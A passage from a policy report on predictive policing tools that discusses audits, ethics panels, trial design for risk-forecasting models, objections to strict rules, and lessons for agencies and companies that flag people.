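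An audit can also expose a poor tool without changing practice. In 2022 the College of Policing recommended that British forces replace the DASH questionnaire for domestic abuse with one that predicts better. Jorgensen and colleagues report that 20 of 39 forces still used DASH in August 2025. A regulator that can give orders may get quicker results. The Dutch probation service used a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec relied on outdated data, breached privacy law and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, and the justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it. The Commission had cited OxRec in its guidelines as an example of the opportunities such systems offer.

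Audits should remain useful with stronger AI, because a better model would not have prevented most of the problems they found. For example, the scores in Chicago were out of date, nobody in Los Angeles had written down what a "quality" contact was, and the police in London shared the list too widely.

But auditors may have less to examine when an officer asks an AI agent to look into someone and then acts on its answer, because there may be no dated list of names. Auditors would need a log of each request, the data the agent used, its answer and what the officer did next. The campaign group Liberty asks for a rule of this kind in *Demand Limits on Police AI*, one that would bar police from using any system that doesn't leave a traceable record of how it reached a decision.

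### Ethics committees and advisory panels

In 2019 West Midlands Police and the area's elected police and crime commissioner set up an independent ethics committee to examine the force's data projects. The committee can only advise, but it publishes its papers. That year it raised concerns about a model meant to identify known offenders who might commit more serious crimes.

The committee also reviewed the National Data Analytics Solution's model of serious violence. A coding fault had made the model seem more accurate than it was. The project's staff found the fault, and Wired learned of it from papers the committee had published. Without those papers, the public might never have heard about it. The committee then rejected a proposal to continue with the model in its existing form. This is probably the best case of an advisory body working as intended, because the committee acted before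 any police force had used the model.

A newer panel, which the British justice ministry set up in early 2026, is less independent. It advises on using data to identify children who might be drawn into crime. A minister, Jake Richards, chairs it, and its members are academics, practitioners and technologists. It first met in late June, under a rule that nobody may reveal who said what.

According to the UK Ministry of Justice's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026), panel members warned that describing children in terms of risk could help to criminalise them, and preferred to speak of needs and strengths. They pointed out that children change quickly between 11 and 15, so earlier trends may not continue, and recommended starting with simple methods whose results families could understand. Some questioned whether services would have the capacity to help the children a model identified.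 Their advice is sensible and fits the evidence from Chicago and Los Angeles, but the ministry has promised only to reflect on it and report back at the next meeting.

The ministry's own case for the work shows why it needs such advice. It notes that 80% of prolific adult offenders received their first caution or conviction as children. This figure is a form of recall, but a decision about a child depends on precision, which here is the share of cautioned or convicted children who become prolific offenders. Suppose a city has 100 prolific offenders, 80 of whom were cautioned or convicted as children. If 4,000 children in the city were cautioned or convicted, only 2% of them became prolific offenders.

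In a broader consultation, Jorgensen and colleagues asked small mixed groups, drawn from 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics, to rate 13 police uses of AI. All four groups that rated individual risk assessment called it unacceptable, because they objected to the idea itself and doubted that it would prevent reoffending. The three groups that rated hot-spot maps would allow them with rigorous checks. Three groups would conditionally allow police to predict who will become a victim, and two were against it.

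Most participants came from networks that work on racial bias in policing, so the results don't represent police or public opinion. But they show that people with very different roles can distinguish between uses of forecasting. Some participants suggested asking what would help a person avoid reoffending, instead of who will reoffend. That would fit the help-only view, but answering the question requires evidence on which help works for whom, and READI was too small to provide it.

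### What a sound trial before use would measure

Several speakers at the National Academies workshop wanted an agency that would test policing technology before police could use it, as the US Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines. Elizabeth Joh, one of the speakers, compared such tools to medicines because both can greatly affect people. Jens Ludwig, an economist at the University of Chicago, said success should mean more than a fall in crime and asked for regular measures of how communities feel about their police.

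Suppose a city wants to offer a service to the people a model ranks as most likely to be shot. It should make a second list using a simple rule, such as the number of arrests in the past year. It can then compare the accuracy of the two lists using old records, without a trial. If the model is hardly more accurate, the city can save its money. If the model is much more accurate, the city should offer the service to a random half of the people on either list, and check whether it does more good for people picked only by the model than for people picked only by the rule.

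The trial has to be large. If participants had the same 16.6% risk as Chicago's top 500, researchers would need about 245 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a service halved the risk. If only 55% accepted the offer, as in READI, researchers would need about 920 in each group. Comparing the two lists would take several times more people, and so probably several cities.

Harm to flagged people is easier to detect because much of it is more common than shootings. If being on a list raised the share of people stopped by police in a year from 30% to 40%, a study could detect the increase with about 350 people in each group. Researchers should also count searches, arrests for minor offences, evictions and lost jobs. They should follow relatives and housemates too, because in Pasco deputies fined a listed boy's mother. Police records would miss much of this, so researchers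 would have to interview people in both groups and decide how much to tell those who don't know that a model flagged them.

A trial result may not last. HART was less accurate on new suspects than on the data used to build it, and Chicago's police were already using the fifth version of their model when RAND published its study of the first. AI companies replace their models much more often, so an 18-month trial could outlast the model it tested. The result would still show whether the service helps people at a given level of risk, but each new model would need a quicker test of its accuracy on recent cases before it replaced the old one.

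Funders could insist on all this without a new agency. Andrew Ferguson suggested at the workshop that future federal grants could require controls on error and racial harm. According to R Street, some members of Congress asked the US Justice Department in 2024 to stop funding these tools until recipients could show that they would not discriminate.

### The case against strict limits

Police leaders and vendors have serious objections to strict rules. Many forces are short of staff, so a tool that helps them decide where to send officers is appealing. Philip Lukens, a former police chief, told the National Academies workshop that demands for validation should be weighed against the urgency of a threat. If a service could halve shootings among Chicago's top 500, waiting 18 months for evidence would mean about 41 more people shot.

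That is a strong argument against withholding help from everyone until a trial ends, but a trial doesn't require this. READI could not take every man who might have benefited, so choosing randomly among eligible men did not reduce the number it served. The argument is weaker for police visits and extra stops, because nobody has shown that they prevent shootings.

A more convincing objection is that strict rules demand money, work and expertise, and so could leave forecasting to big forces and big companies. Durham gave up HART partly because of the work needed to keep it within legal and ethical rules. Small American departments could not pay for a trial, and David Weisburd pointed out at the workshop that some lack the knowledge to question a vendor about its product. One answer is to test a tool once, nationally, and ask each department only to check its accuracy locally.

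Vendors want to protect their code, and police worry that disclosure could teach offenders to avoid detection. But PredPol's founders published its algorithm and still sold the software widely. Some secrecy about who is on a list is easier to defend than secrecy about how a score works. Legal safeguards may also arrive late. The European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk AI because the technical standards that companies would follow might not be ready.

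The wider political pressure is to use more AI. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) describes a plan to give the EU's police agency much more access to personal data as part of a wider expansion.

These objections are strongest for maps of places, where a mistake mostly wastes patrol time, and for voluntary offers of help. They are much weaker for lists that police use against individuals, because the benefits of those programmes are unproven and some of the harms are documented in court records.

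### Lessons for other agencies and companies

Rules should cover what an organisation does to the people it flags, whatever method it uses to choose them. Pasco flagged people using only a points score and staff judgement, and its deputies still harassed families. An employer or landlord who rejects people using a crude checklist can do as much damage as one who uses AI, but a law that applies only to AI would not cover the checklist.

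Agencies should record what happens after every flag, including when officers find nothing. Operation LASER's records were too poor for auditors to assess its effect. The US Border Patrol could avoid this problem by logging each vehicle its algorithm flags and the result of each search. AI companies that report users to the police could publish how many of their reports led officers to a real threat.

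Information collected to help people needs a hard-to-remove barrier against sharing it for other purposes. READI did not give law enforcement the names its model identified, whereas Chicago's police scores reached prosecutors and London's list reached landlords and schools. A health service or chatbot company that predicts who is in danger faces the same temptation to share its predictions. The EU's ban would often not prevent this, because the European Commission says the ban generally covers private companies only when they act for the police or have a legal duty to predict crime.

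Before paying for a model, a buyer should test it on the people it will assess and compare it with a simple rule. The Public Safety Assessment led some courts to detain too many people because violent reoffending was much rarer among their defendants than in the data used to build the tool. In Chicago, a simple formula using ten facts about each person provided most of the benefit of the full model. An insurer or benefits agency might still choose to pay for a full model, but it should first know how much more benefit that model provides.

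An organisation that relies on a human reviewer should measure how well the reviewer performs. It could slip cases with known answers into the queue and count how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how many correct flags they reject. Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits within a few years, so the organisation would need to repeat the test regularly.
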